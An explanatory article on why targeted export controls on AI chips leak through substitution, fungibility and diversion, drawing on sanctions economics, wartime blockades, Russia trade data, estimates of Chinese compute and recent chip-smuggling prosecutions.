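# How substitution undoes targeted AI restrictions, and when it does not

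## What does it mean to say that an AI input can be replaced?

Developers make an AI model from several inputs. They collect data, mostly text and images, and write algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns from the data. They run the algorithms on specialised chips, using thousands at a time for a large model. This produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the file can copy it and run the model on other chips. Skilled people design and maintain all of this. Governments and companies have tried to restrict each of these inputs. For instance, the United States requires a licence to ship powerful AI chips to China, and many developers keep their weights secret.

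Most such measures are targeted restrictions, which block one named item, user, use, place or quantity and leave the rest of the market open. They fail when the restricted party gets the same result another way.

More rules target chips than any other AI input. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips. Officials can also measure a chip's operations per second much more easily than the value of a dataset or algorithm.

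Governments prefer narrow rules because broad ones hurt their own side. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. When it revised the American chip controls, BIS (2023) wrote that it wanted them "as focused as possible" and did not want to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that broad controls would let foreign products, including Chinese ones, fill the gap. This is also an argument about substitution, in which the seller's customers switch to other products. Similar thinking lay behind the decision in January 2026 to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. BIS (2026) quoted Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

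Sellers favor narrow rules for a simpler reason, because they lose fewer customers under them. The broadest American scheme so far, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and within four months BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the agency formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

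### The routes round a narrow rule

The most obvious way around a restriction is to get the forbidden item indirectly. For example, a trading company in a third country lawfully buys restricted chips and resells them to a buyer in China. Export officials call this diversion.

A buyer can also choose a different item that does the same job. In October 2023, a year after the first American limits on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that some chips outside those limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". A buyer can also get much the same capability by buying a larger number of small chips.

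Sometimes the replacement is a different kind of input. A developer who is short of chips can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, to reach a given level of ability with less computing. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to stay under a legal limit on training compute. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and an input with no good replacement is a bottleneck.

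Substitution can also mean moving the activity elsewhere. A company that cannot import chips can rent time on the same chips in a data centre abroad, so that only data crosses the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping circumvention through data centres in third countries.

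All of these are cases of substitution, in which another supplier, chip, input or location replaces what the rule blocked. Fungibility undoes a rule without any replacement. A permitted unit goes where the rule allows, but because units are interchangeable, it frees another unit for the forbidden use.

### Fungibility, worked through

Suppose a firm owns 100 unrestricted chips and uses 60 for military work and 40 for commercial work. A government then licenses it to buy 40 more, for commercial use only. The firm uses the new chips for its commercial work, as the licence requires, and moves the 40 chips they replace to military work.

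| | Before the licence | After the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Own chips on military work | 60 | 100 |
| Own chips on commercial work | 40 | 0 |
| Licensed chips on commercial work | 0 | 40 |
| Total on military work | 60 | 100 |

Military use has risen by two-thirds. An inspector who checks the 40 licensed chips will find them all used for commercial work, because the firm has obeyed the licence.

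The idea comes from research on foreign aid. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, describe a government that pays for education and defence and receives a grant earmarked for education. If it would have funded the schools anyway, it can cut its own education spending and use the savings for defence. They call aid fully fungible when the government can treat the whole grant as ordinary revenue, fully non-fungible when the whole grant adds to what would have been spent on schools without it, and partially fungible in between.

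The chip example assumes that the firm wants no more commercial computing than it already had. A firm that always splits its chips 60 to 40 between military and commercial work would use 84 of its 140 for military work and 56 for commercial work. The licence would then add 24 military chips instead of 40, even though the chips would still be fully fungible in the economists' sense. A firm that uses none of its own chips for commercial work has none to move to military work, so the licence condition works for that firm. The size of the effect depends on what the buyer would have done without the licence, which nobody can observe.

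The evidence on whether aid is fungible is mixed. Using data on 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990, Feyzioglu and colleagues found that governments that received earmarked loans for agriculture, education and energy cut their own spending in those sectors and used the money elsewhere. Loans for transport and communication went entirely to their stated purpose. Earlier studies of single countries found no sign of fungibility in Indonesia and a lot in the Dominican Republic. A later paper on education and health, *Is foreign aid fungible?*, argued that much of this work gave biased estimates because it did not separate aid that passes through the recipient's budget from aid that does not. In the accounts, aid that never enters the budget can look like money the government diverted. So fungibility occurs in some sectors and not in others, and an analyst cannot tell how large it is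 just from knowing how it works.

Donors also struggle to prevent it. Feyzioglu and colleagues point out that a donor would need to know what the government had planned to spend, which is hard when budgets vary from year to year and several donors contribute at once. An export agency has a similar problem with a firm that keeps adding chips from several suppliers.

Substitution and fungibility call for different remedies. A government can respond to substitution by extending its rule to the substitute, such as a near-equal chip or a data centre abroad. This does not limit fungibility when the freed chips were never under the rule. To limit fungibility, the government can instead cap how many units the buyer may have or attach a condition to everything the buyer owns.

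### How much comes back

Since nearly every control leaks somewhere, the useful quantity is the size of the leak relative to what the control stopped. Call it the displacement rate, *d*: the share of a blocked supply that comes back by another route. Then

net effect of a control = blocked supply × (1 − *d*)

If a control blocks 100,000 chips and the target recovers the equivalent of 30,000 through diversion, renting and weaker domestic chips, *d* is 0.3 and the control has still removed the equivalent of 70,000. If the target recovers the equivalent of all 100,000, *d* is 1 and the control has removed nothing on net.

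A smuggling case shows only that *d* is above zero. Five thousand recovered chips mean a *d* of 0.05 if the control blocked 100,000 chips and 0.5 if it blocked 10,000, but reports of smuggling seldom include the number blocked. *d* can also change over time, since a new domestic factory can raise it years after the rule took effect. The formula leaves out cost and delay, so a firm that recovers all its chips a year late and at double the price still has a *d* of 1.

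Compliance is no better as a guide. In the example of the 100-chip firm, suppose the commercial-use condition was meant to keep 40 chips' worth of computing out of military work. All 40 came back, so *d* is 1, even though nobody broke a rule.

### Counting chips: TPP and the H100-equivalent

To add a smuggled chip to a weaker domestic one, an analyst needs a common unit. American rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

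TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions of times per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts this as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts fast arithmetic on short numbers and slower arithmetic on long ones on the same scale.

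GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* lists Nvidia's H100, long the standard AI chip, at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which the October 2023 rule put a chip in its most tightly controlled class. TPP counts only the "dense" rate. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" rate, about twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, and using that rate would give about double the correct TPP.

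Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by ordering more, smaller chips, so BIS added a second test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls in the top class if its density is at least 5.92, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less.

Analysts outside government more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express computing power as a number of H100s. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The unit makes very different chips comparable. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or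 about 2.5 per chip.

H100e doesn't account for how fast a chip can fetch a model's weights from memory, which takes up much of the chip's time when it answers users' questions. The H100 and H200 each count as one H100e and have the same 8-bit rate, hence the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80 and moves data at 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35. IFP, an American think tank, treats the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. In Nvidia's own tests, which GMI Cloud cites, the H200 ran one well-known model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

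The gap also appears in the totals. By an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw computing capacity, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even a correction for memory can mislead if it counts only high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside most AI chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chip, which has none and so scores zero on that measure, yet moves data many times faster than Nvidia's B200 because its memory is on the chip.

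### How an export licence works

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular sale. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of named organisations, and a sale to one of them can require a licence even when the same item could be sold to a neighbouring organisation without one. For advanced chips, the buyer's ownership matters too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller needs a licence to supply a firm with a Chinese parent company, wherever the firm operates.

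An exporter's chance of getting a required licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse the application. Under a presumption of approval, they expect to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

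The seller must also certify that the sale complies with the rules against military use, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples before export. Buyers can get around the military-use condition in the way the 100-chip example shows. The volume cap is harder to get around because it limits how many chips licensed sales can free for other uses, however buyers reallocate their stock. But the cap rises with American sales. If American customers have received 200,000 units, up to 100,000 may go to China and Macau.

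The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster. A seller anywhere now also needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

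Once chips are delivered, a licence depends on someone who can see what happens to them. Ansari points out that export controls rely on officials being able to verify who is using a chip and for what, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted firm from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves do not provide these abilities.

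## What does the economics of sanctions predict?

In the two world wars, each side blockaded or bombed the other's supplies and then waited for a collapse that usually did not come. The economist Mancur Olson argued in two studies from the early 1960s that planners had focused on goods when they should have considered how those goods were used. Any good has some uses that matter a great deal and others that hardly matter, and a country that loses part of its supply gives up the uses it can most easily spare. The economic historian Mark Harrison retells the argument in a VoxEU column, quoting Olson's rule that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". On this view, only uses are essential, and people can usually serve an essential use in several ways.

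Olson tested the idea on food, which most people would call essential. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months, yet Britons were eating about as many calories per head as before. Farmers grew more, and the government rationed luxuries but not bread or potatoes.

### Ball bearings and rubber

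Ball bearings looked like a better target because every military vehicle needed them, and a few factories around the town of Schweinfurt held about half of Germany's capacity to make them. American bombers largely destroyed those factories between August and October 1943, with heavy losses of aircraft and crews. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which assessed the air campaign for the American government, later found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production", as Harrison (2023) recounts in *Economic Warfare*.

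German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do. They switched to plain bearings there, ran down their stocks and kept the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them. Meanwhile the authorities took workers and equipment from other industries and rebuilt the lost capacity at scattered sites. Olson partly blamed such disappointments on models that assume inputs are used in fixed proportions. Such a model predicts that halving the supply of ball bearings will halve the number of tanks, because it leaves out the option of using plain bearings instead.

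The United States had a much harder time with rubber. By April 1942 Japan had taken nearly all the plantations of Southeast Asia, and with them 97% of the American supply of natural rubber. No other input left the country with so few alternatives, according to Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*. Tyres took 70% of the rubber, and no other material could replace it in them. A year's output from the sources still open to the Allies in Africa and Latin America would have met American demand for about two weeks. The stockpile peaked at 634,000 long tons, roughly ten months' supply at the previous year's consumption of 781,000.

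Americans did find a substitute, but slowly and at great expense. The government built 51 synthetic rubber plants, which made about 1.34 million tons during the war. Field estimates that building the plants and running them for two years cost more than $2 billion, about what the country spent on the atomic bomb. Buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million. But manufacturers still had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product, so the shrinking stock of natural rubber, which was below 94,000 tons by the end of 1944, limited what they could make.

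Rubber is about as favorable a case for a blockade as history offers, yet the American war effort continued. Field claims that the shortage lowered manufacturing productivity and limited what the military could do, which is well short of collapse.

### Slow effects

Olson still saw some use in blockades. He expected substitution to work best in a rich country, which has plenty of trivial uses to give up, and against a partial cut, which leaves enough for the uses that matter. He used German oil to show the limits of substitution. Germany had little oil of its own and already used a substitute, fuel made from coal. In August 1944 it lost access to the Romanian oilfields, and repeated bombing of the synthetic fuel plants pushed supply below consumption. By December the German army was planning an offensive that depended on capturing Allied fuel.

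Harrison adds that an attacker may see little effect for years, because every adaptation takes resources and a government at war can take most of them from civilians. A British survey team measured this by comparing 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others, but war production fell only 6% short, and that shortfall shrank as German managers got better at shifting the losses to civilian industry.

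German industry could not make up for shortages forever. After the Allies turned to bombing the railways in September 1944, rail shipments fell, and arms production followed a month or two later. In Harrison's account, industry had by then used up its stocks and its room to economise, and production collapsed quickly. He admits that the statistical evidence is thin, because it consists of ten monthly data points from a period when much else in Germany was also failing.

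In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, Broadberry and Harrison (2025) draw on cases from three centuries and conclude that countermeasures regularly blunted sanctions and blockades, but at a real cost to the target. They also warn that cause and effect are hard to separate because so much else changes during a conflict. Harrison writes in VoxEU's *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson* that the target's loss is the cost of adapting. This is generally less than the value of everything the target used to do with the lost supply.

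### Putting numbers on substitution

The cost of adapting depends on how well one input can stand in for another. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × X₁^ρ + (1 − a) × X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and X₁ and X₂ are the quantities of two inputs, each measured as a fraction of its level before the cut. The weight *a* is the first input's initial share of spending. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If the first input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the second, firms reduce their use of the first relative to the second by about σ%. The exponent ρ (rho) is shorthand. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, X₁^a × X₂^(1 − a).

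Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (*a* = 0.5) and a government blocks 90% of the first, so X₁ drops from 1 to 0.1.

| Elasticity σ | Output if the second input stays the same | Second input needed to restore full output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times as much |
| 5 | 0.51 | 2.1 times as much |

At an elasticity of 5, ρ is 0.8, and 0.1 to the power 0.8 is 0.158. The average of 0.158 and 1 is 0.579, which gives an output of 0.51. The target has lost 90% of one input and about half its output, but it can recover fully by slightly more than doubling the other input.

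At an elasticity of 0.2, even an unlimited supply of the second input would leave output at 12% of its full level, because the first input is a bottleneck. The exponent ρ is −4, and 0.1 to the power −4 is 10,000, so the scarce input alone adds half of that, 5,000, to the sum in brackets. Full output requires a sum of 1, and a larger sum means lower output because the exponent is negative. More of the second input shrinks only its own term, which was already tiny. Blending synthetic with natural rubber worked in a similar way.

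Most inputs account for far less than half of spending, and when an input's share is small, even slight substitution can prevent most of the loss. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) applies the same kind of function to natural gas in Germany, giving gas a weight of 1%. A 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20% if firms could not substitute at all, by 2.7% with an elasticity of 0.05, and by 0.2% with an elasticity of 1.

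That reassurance depends on the size of the cut, however. With the same function, 1% weight and elasticity of 0.05, a 90% cut reduces output to about 13% of its old level. This is Olson's point about partial cuts in mathematical form. A little flexibility is enough to cope with a moderate shortage of a minor input, but far from enough to cope with an almost total one.

### Choosing what to ban

A government rarely controls the whole supply of anything, so it also has to ask what other countries will sell. Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2024), in *On the Design of Effective Sanctions*, worked out a criterion for choosing among about 5,000 traded products. Rearranged a little, their formula for the target's loss of output when a coalition bans one product is

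loss ≈ λ × [p + (1 − θ) × p²], where p = −ln(1 − Ω)/(σ − 1)

Here λ (lambda) is the target's spending on the product as a share of its GDP, and Ω (omega) is the coalition's share of that spending before the ban. σ now describes how easily buyers can swap one country's version of the product for another's, and *p* is the rise in the product's price for the target, on a logarithmic scale. θ (theta) describes how easily the firms that use the product can switch to other inputs. Hausmann and colleagues set θ at 1 for consumer goods, which makes the squared term zero, and at 0.2 for goods that firms use in production.

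The harm rises steeply with Ω. If the coalition supplied half the market, buyers have to double their purchases from other suppliers to make up the loss. If it supplied 90%, they have to buy ten times as much from the others, and at 99%, a hundred times as much. The next table covers a product on which the target spends 1% of GDP and uses σ = 5 and θ = 0.2, the values Hausmann and colleagues use to illustrate the curve.

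| Coalition's share of supply | Rise in the product's effective price | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 19% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 78% | 0.84% |
| 99% | 216% | 2.2% |

Recruiting the suppliers of the last nine percentage points adds more harm than recruiting the suppliers of the first ninety. The formula is an approximation, and a rough one for shocks as large as those in the bottom row, but this pattern is clear enough.

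Hausmann and colleagues estimated the effect of the actual bans on exports to Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The welfare loss was typically about 100 times larger for Russia than for the countries imposing the bans. Better coordination and targeting could have increased Russia's loss by about 80%, with little or no extra loss to the coalition. The European Union and the United States had tended to ban products that Russia bought in large amounts, whether or not it could easily replace them. More than half of the products that either one restricted were not restricted by the other.

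These results come from a model that assumes perfect enforcement, with nobody shipping banned goods through a third country. The model also measures damage to the whole economy, so a government that mainly wants to deprive an army of components would need a different ranking.

### What happened in Russia

Enforcement was far from perfect. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records to compare imports that Western governments had banned with imports that they had not, before and after the invasion. Imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 55% relative to other trade. Imports of the same products from countries on better terms with Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Across all suppliers, imports of the sanctioned products fell by 27%. New routes therefore made up about half the loss, a displacement rate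 of around 0.5.

Most of this was Russian buyers getting the same products as before by another route, not switching to substitutes. Russian customs forms list both the country that made a product and the country that shipped it, so Egorov and colleagues could tell a Turkish machine from a German machine sent through Turkey. Almost all the extra trade from friendly countries was in rerouted goods, and about two-thirds of the increase was in goods made in the sanctioning countries themselves.

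Traders evaded sanctions on Russia by declaring goods as crossing the country on their way to a neighbouring one, where the goods never arrived, according to *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024). They probably also labelled banned goods as similar ones that were still legal. But trade through Central Asia and the Caucasus, the best-known detour, came to only a fraction of what Western countries had once sold to Russia directly, according to Beata Javorcik, chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

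Russian companies were still worse off with a displacement rate of one half. Companies that had relied on imports that were later banned lost 14% of their revenue relative to similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Egorov and colleagues found no recovery in 2023 and no sign that competitors had taken over the lost business.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports a bigger fall in imports, of more than half by value, for the 50 types of goods that matter most to weapons makers. China's share of these imports has risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75%. But products differ a great deal. By 2023, Chinese suppliers had replaced nearly all Western sales of static converters, a type of power equipment. For parts used in radar, transmission and display equipment, China's share doubled while the value of its sales fell by more than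 half. In processors and controllers, the category closest to AI chips, Hong Kong took over the Western volumes, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of the chips are still Western but arrive by a new route.

Russia also pays more for these goods. By 2025 it was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, and measured against world prices, the premium stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that such estimates depend heavily on how researchers handle odd prices and mixed units. Other researchers find a smaller mark-up across a wider set of goods. Fortune (2025) reported a Bank of Finland institute's estimate that the median price of sanctioned Chinese goods rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for goods from elsewhere. CEPII (2025), a French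 research centre, estimates a 12% rise for Russian imports in general.

Higher prices can make a control look weaker than it is. The quantity of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia fell by 13% over those three years, as Fortune notes. The value of those sales still rose by 76%, because the price had doubled.

### Germany without Russian gas

Russia also tried withholding a supply of its own, gas, which provides another test. Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia before the war. Russia cut deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. That spring, the head of the chemicals company BASF had asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Studies for trade unions and business associations predicted output losses of 6 to 12%. Moll, Schularick and several other economists had predicted 1 to 3%, and the chancellor publicly rebuked them for it.

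Output in fact grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues are assessing their own forecast, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe how the economy would have done with Russian gas. But a 12% loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have boomed, which is implausible.

The missing Russian gas was equal to 41% of Germany's normal consumption. Other suppliers made up 33 percentage points, and German users cut their consumption by 20%, which left some gas to store. Industry used 26% less. Production fell by close to 20% in the most energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, but barely fell in the rest of industry. One reason is that manufacturers could buy gas-intensive materials such as ammonia abroad, which let them import the gas in another form. Similarly, a company can use chips without importing them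 by renting computing time in a foreign data centre.

The adjustment was expensive, since Germany's spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4%. The industrialists' fears had some basis, because many production processes cannot run without gas. But Moll and colleagues think the industrialists were wrong to generalise from one process to a whole economy, where customers can switch to a different product or producer even when no single factory can change its methods. The same caution applies to engineers' statements that a model cannot run without a particular chip.

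### Why substitution gets easier with time

Elasticities of substitution grow with the time people have to adjust, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Some German glassmakers, for example, converted furnaces from gas to oil, but this could not be done overnight. In the first week a buyer can only use up stocks or do without. In a year it can find new suppliers and redesign products, and in several years it can build an industry, as the Americans did with synthetic rubber. A control that starts in the top row of the first table may therefore move to the bottom row over time.

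Existing stocks complicate this because they protect the target at first. Hausmann and colleagues make this point about machinery, where a year's imports are small compared with the machines already in use. The same applies to AI chips, so a company with a large stock when a rule takes effect may be little affected for a year or more. The damage should then grow as the old chips wear out or fall behind, and shrink once replacements arrive. A long public debate before the rule gives the target time to stock up and start work on alternatives.

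Theory does not predict how long the shrinking takes. More than four years after the invasion, Russia's imports of war-critical goods were still below their pre-war level, although its weapons industry needed more of them than before.

### When a narrow control should bind

A narrow control must cut deep enough to reach the use that the government cares about, because the target gives up its least valuable uses first. If military work needs a tenth of a country's chips, a control that removes 80% of them need not take any from the military. Training a very large model takes a much bigger share of a company's chips, so the same cut could hurt training.

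A rule that restricts a single item can work if that item has no good replacement. A chip just above a legal threshold is easy to replace because the chip just below it does nearly the same job. High-bandwidth memory is a more promising target because most AI chips depend on it, although a few, such as Groq's, don't use it.

The control also has to last as long as the government needs it to. If the government needs a two-year delay and the target takes five years to build its own supply, later substitution does not make the control a failure. A government that wants to deny the target a capability permanently has to keep finding new bottlenecks.

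Even sanctions on a short list of items must cover many countries. American submarines had largely suppressed Japan's sea trade in the Pacific by 1944. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) quotes historians who call this the most effective naval blockade ever. Germany was harder to seal off because it had neutral neighbours. When the British closed Germany's North Sea ports in the First World War, German trade moved to the Netherlands and Sweden, and Allied exports to both countries surged. The Allies responded by pressing the neutrals to import no more than they needed for themselves, certifying ships and cargoes, and blacklisting traders. They also put pressure on friendly countries. In 1914 Britain stopped shipments of Asian rubber to the United States for two weeks, until the Americans agreed not to re-export it to Germany through the Netherlands.

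## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese companies?

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) counts the AI chips that Chinese companies can use, inside China or elsewhere. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), or 14% of a world total of 20 million.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
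| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By these medians, foreign chips still provided about two-thirds of the total three and a half years after the first controls. Smuggling provided about a sixth of the total, while legal purchases and remote use together provided just over half. American rules mostly allowed remote use when ChinaTalk made its count, so most of the foreign computing power reached Chinese companies legally.

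The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the companies that sold the chips publish their accounts. The figure for remote use is the least reliable. The four big American cloud companies would not say how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, so ChinaTalk estimated the size of known data-centre projects, many of them in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the result to allow for unknown ones. Smuggling is almost as hard to measure. The figure for Chinese-made chips relies on advertised performance, which the chips may not reach, and none of the figures in the table account for chips that have burned out. It is somewhat reassuring that a colleague who worked separately, starting from the computing that Chinese models need, reached nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk claims the total is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

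### Chips designed to fit the rules

Until October 2022, Nvidia could sell its A100 chip in China without a licence. The controls introduced that month set limits on how fast a chip does arithmetic and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip that stayed under either limit was exempt, and Nvidia designed two such chips for China.

| Chip | When Chinese buyers could get it | Number bought | H100e | What Nvidia cut |
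|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | Nothing |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | Speed of links between chips |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | Speed of links between chips |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | Arithmetic speed |

The A800 and H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100. Their slower links mattered mainly for training large models, when thousands of chips split the calculation and sit idle while they wait for each other's results. But engineers can arrange the calculation so that chips exchange less data, and a job that fits on a few chips is barely slowed. Chinese companies got about 155,000 H100e from these two chips in one year, compared with 62,000 from the A100 in the two years before the controls. Demand for AI chips was growing quickly, so the increase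 does not show that the rule helped them, but the rule clearly did not stop them from getting more computing power.

In October 2023 the American government began judging chips on arithmetic alone, using the TPP and performance-density tests. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200. By ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that gives it a TPP of roughly 2,370, about half the 4,800 threshold for the most tightly controlled class. But Nvidia kept the H20's memory very fast, which suits the chip to answering users' questions. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for this work. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, made a similar chip, the MI308X, and sold about 32,500 to China.

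Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. In April 2025 the American government required a licence for the H20, which stopped the sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

Chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to fit the rules make up more than four-fifths of the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's table. The first redesign, the H800, was a better substitute than the second, the H20. An H800 could replace an H100 in most work with some loss of efficiency, but a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, plus the electricity and links to run them. Because a control on one specification works only for uses that depend on it, the 2023 rule cut deeply into training but left a good chip for running finished models.

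Some chips just below the current limits, such as Nvidia's L20 and L2, remain legal. Chinese companies have bought relatively few of them, according to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates China for the US Congress. The committee was more worried about the H200, which the US government began licensing in January.

### How diversion works

Smugglers can supply restricted chips that redesigned versions cannot replace. A Chinese buyer needs a company elsewhere that can order servers containing these chips without arousing suspicion. That company tells the seller it will use the servers itself. Once they arrive, it or a freight firm repacks them, changes the paperwork and sends them on to China, often through another country. Brokers in China can then find customers fairly openly, because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States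 controls. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

The intermediaries are often improvised. American prosecutors say that one group used a Florida property firm, Janford Realtor, to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand. They accuse a Californian company, ALX Solutions, of making at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The money for those shipments came from firms in Hong Kong and China that were not the stated users, which a careful seller might have noticed. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that in a third case, workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and declared them as adapters. That case involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, though the group may only have tried to export some of them.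 One defendant has pleaded guilty.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the later cases, the October 2026 arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that he sent more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork. Some contained RTX 4090 and 5090 chips, which Nvidia sells mainly for video games. In cases like these, investigators worked from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the chips do not transmit their location. Several groups, including Rajaraman and colleagues, are designing ways to check where chips are.

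Public records also show a smaller trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it could count only chips named in the documents. The figures are far smaller than those for the largest alleged schemes, whose organisers had more to lose by leaving accurate records.

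### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, a large American server maker: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the men's direction, claiming the servers were for its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers were sent this way in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

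The buyer had to show auditors that it still had the machines. The indictment alleges that the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies for the manufacturer's audit and later for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the copies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels. If a court accepts this account, counting boxes is a poor way to check that a buyer still has the machines.

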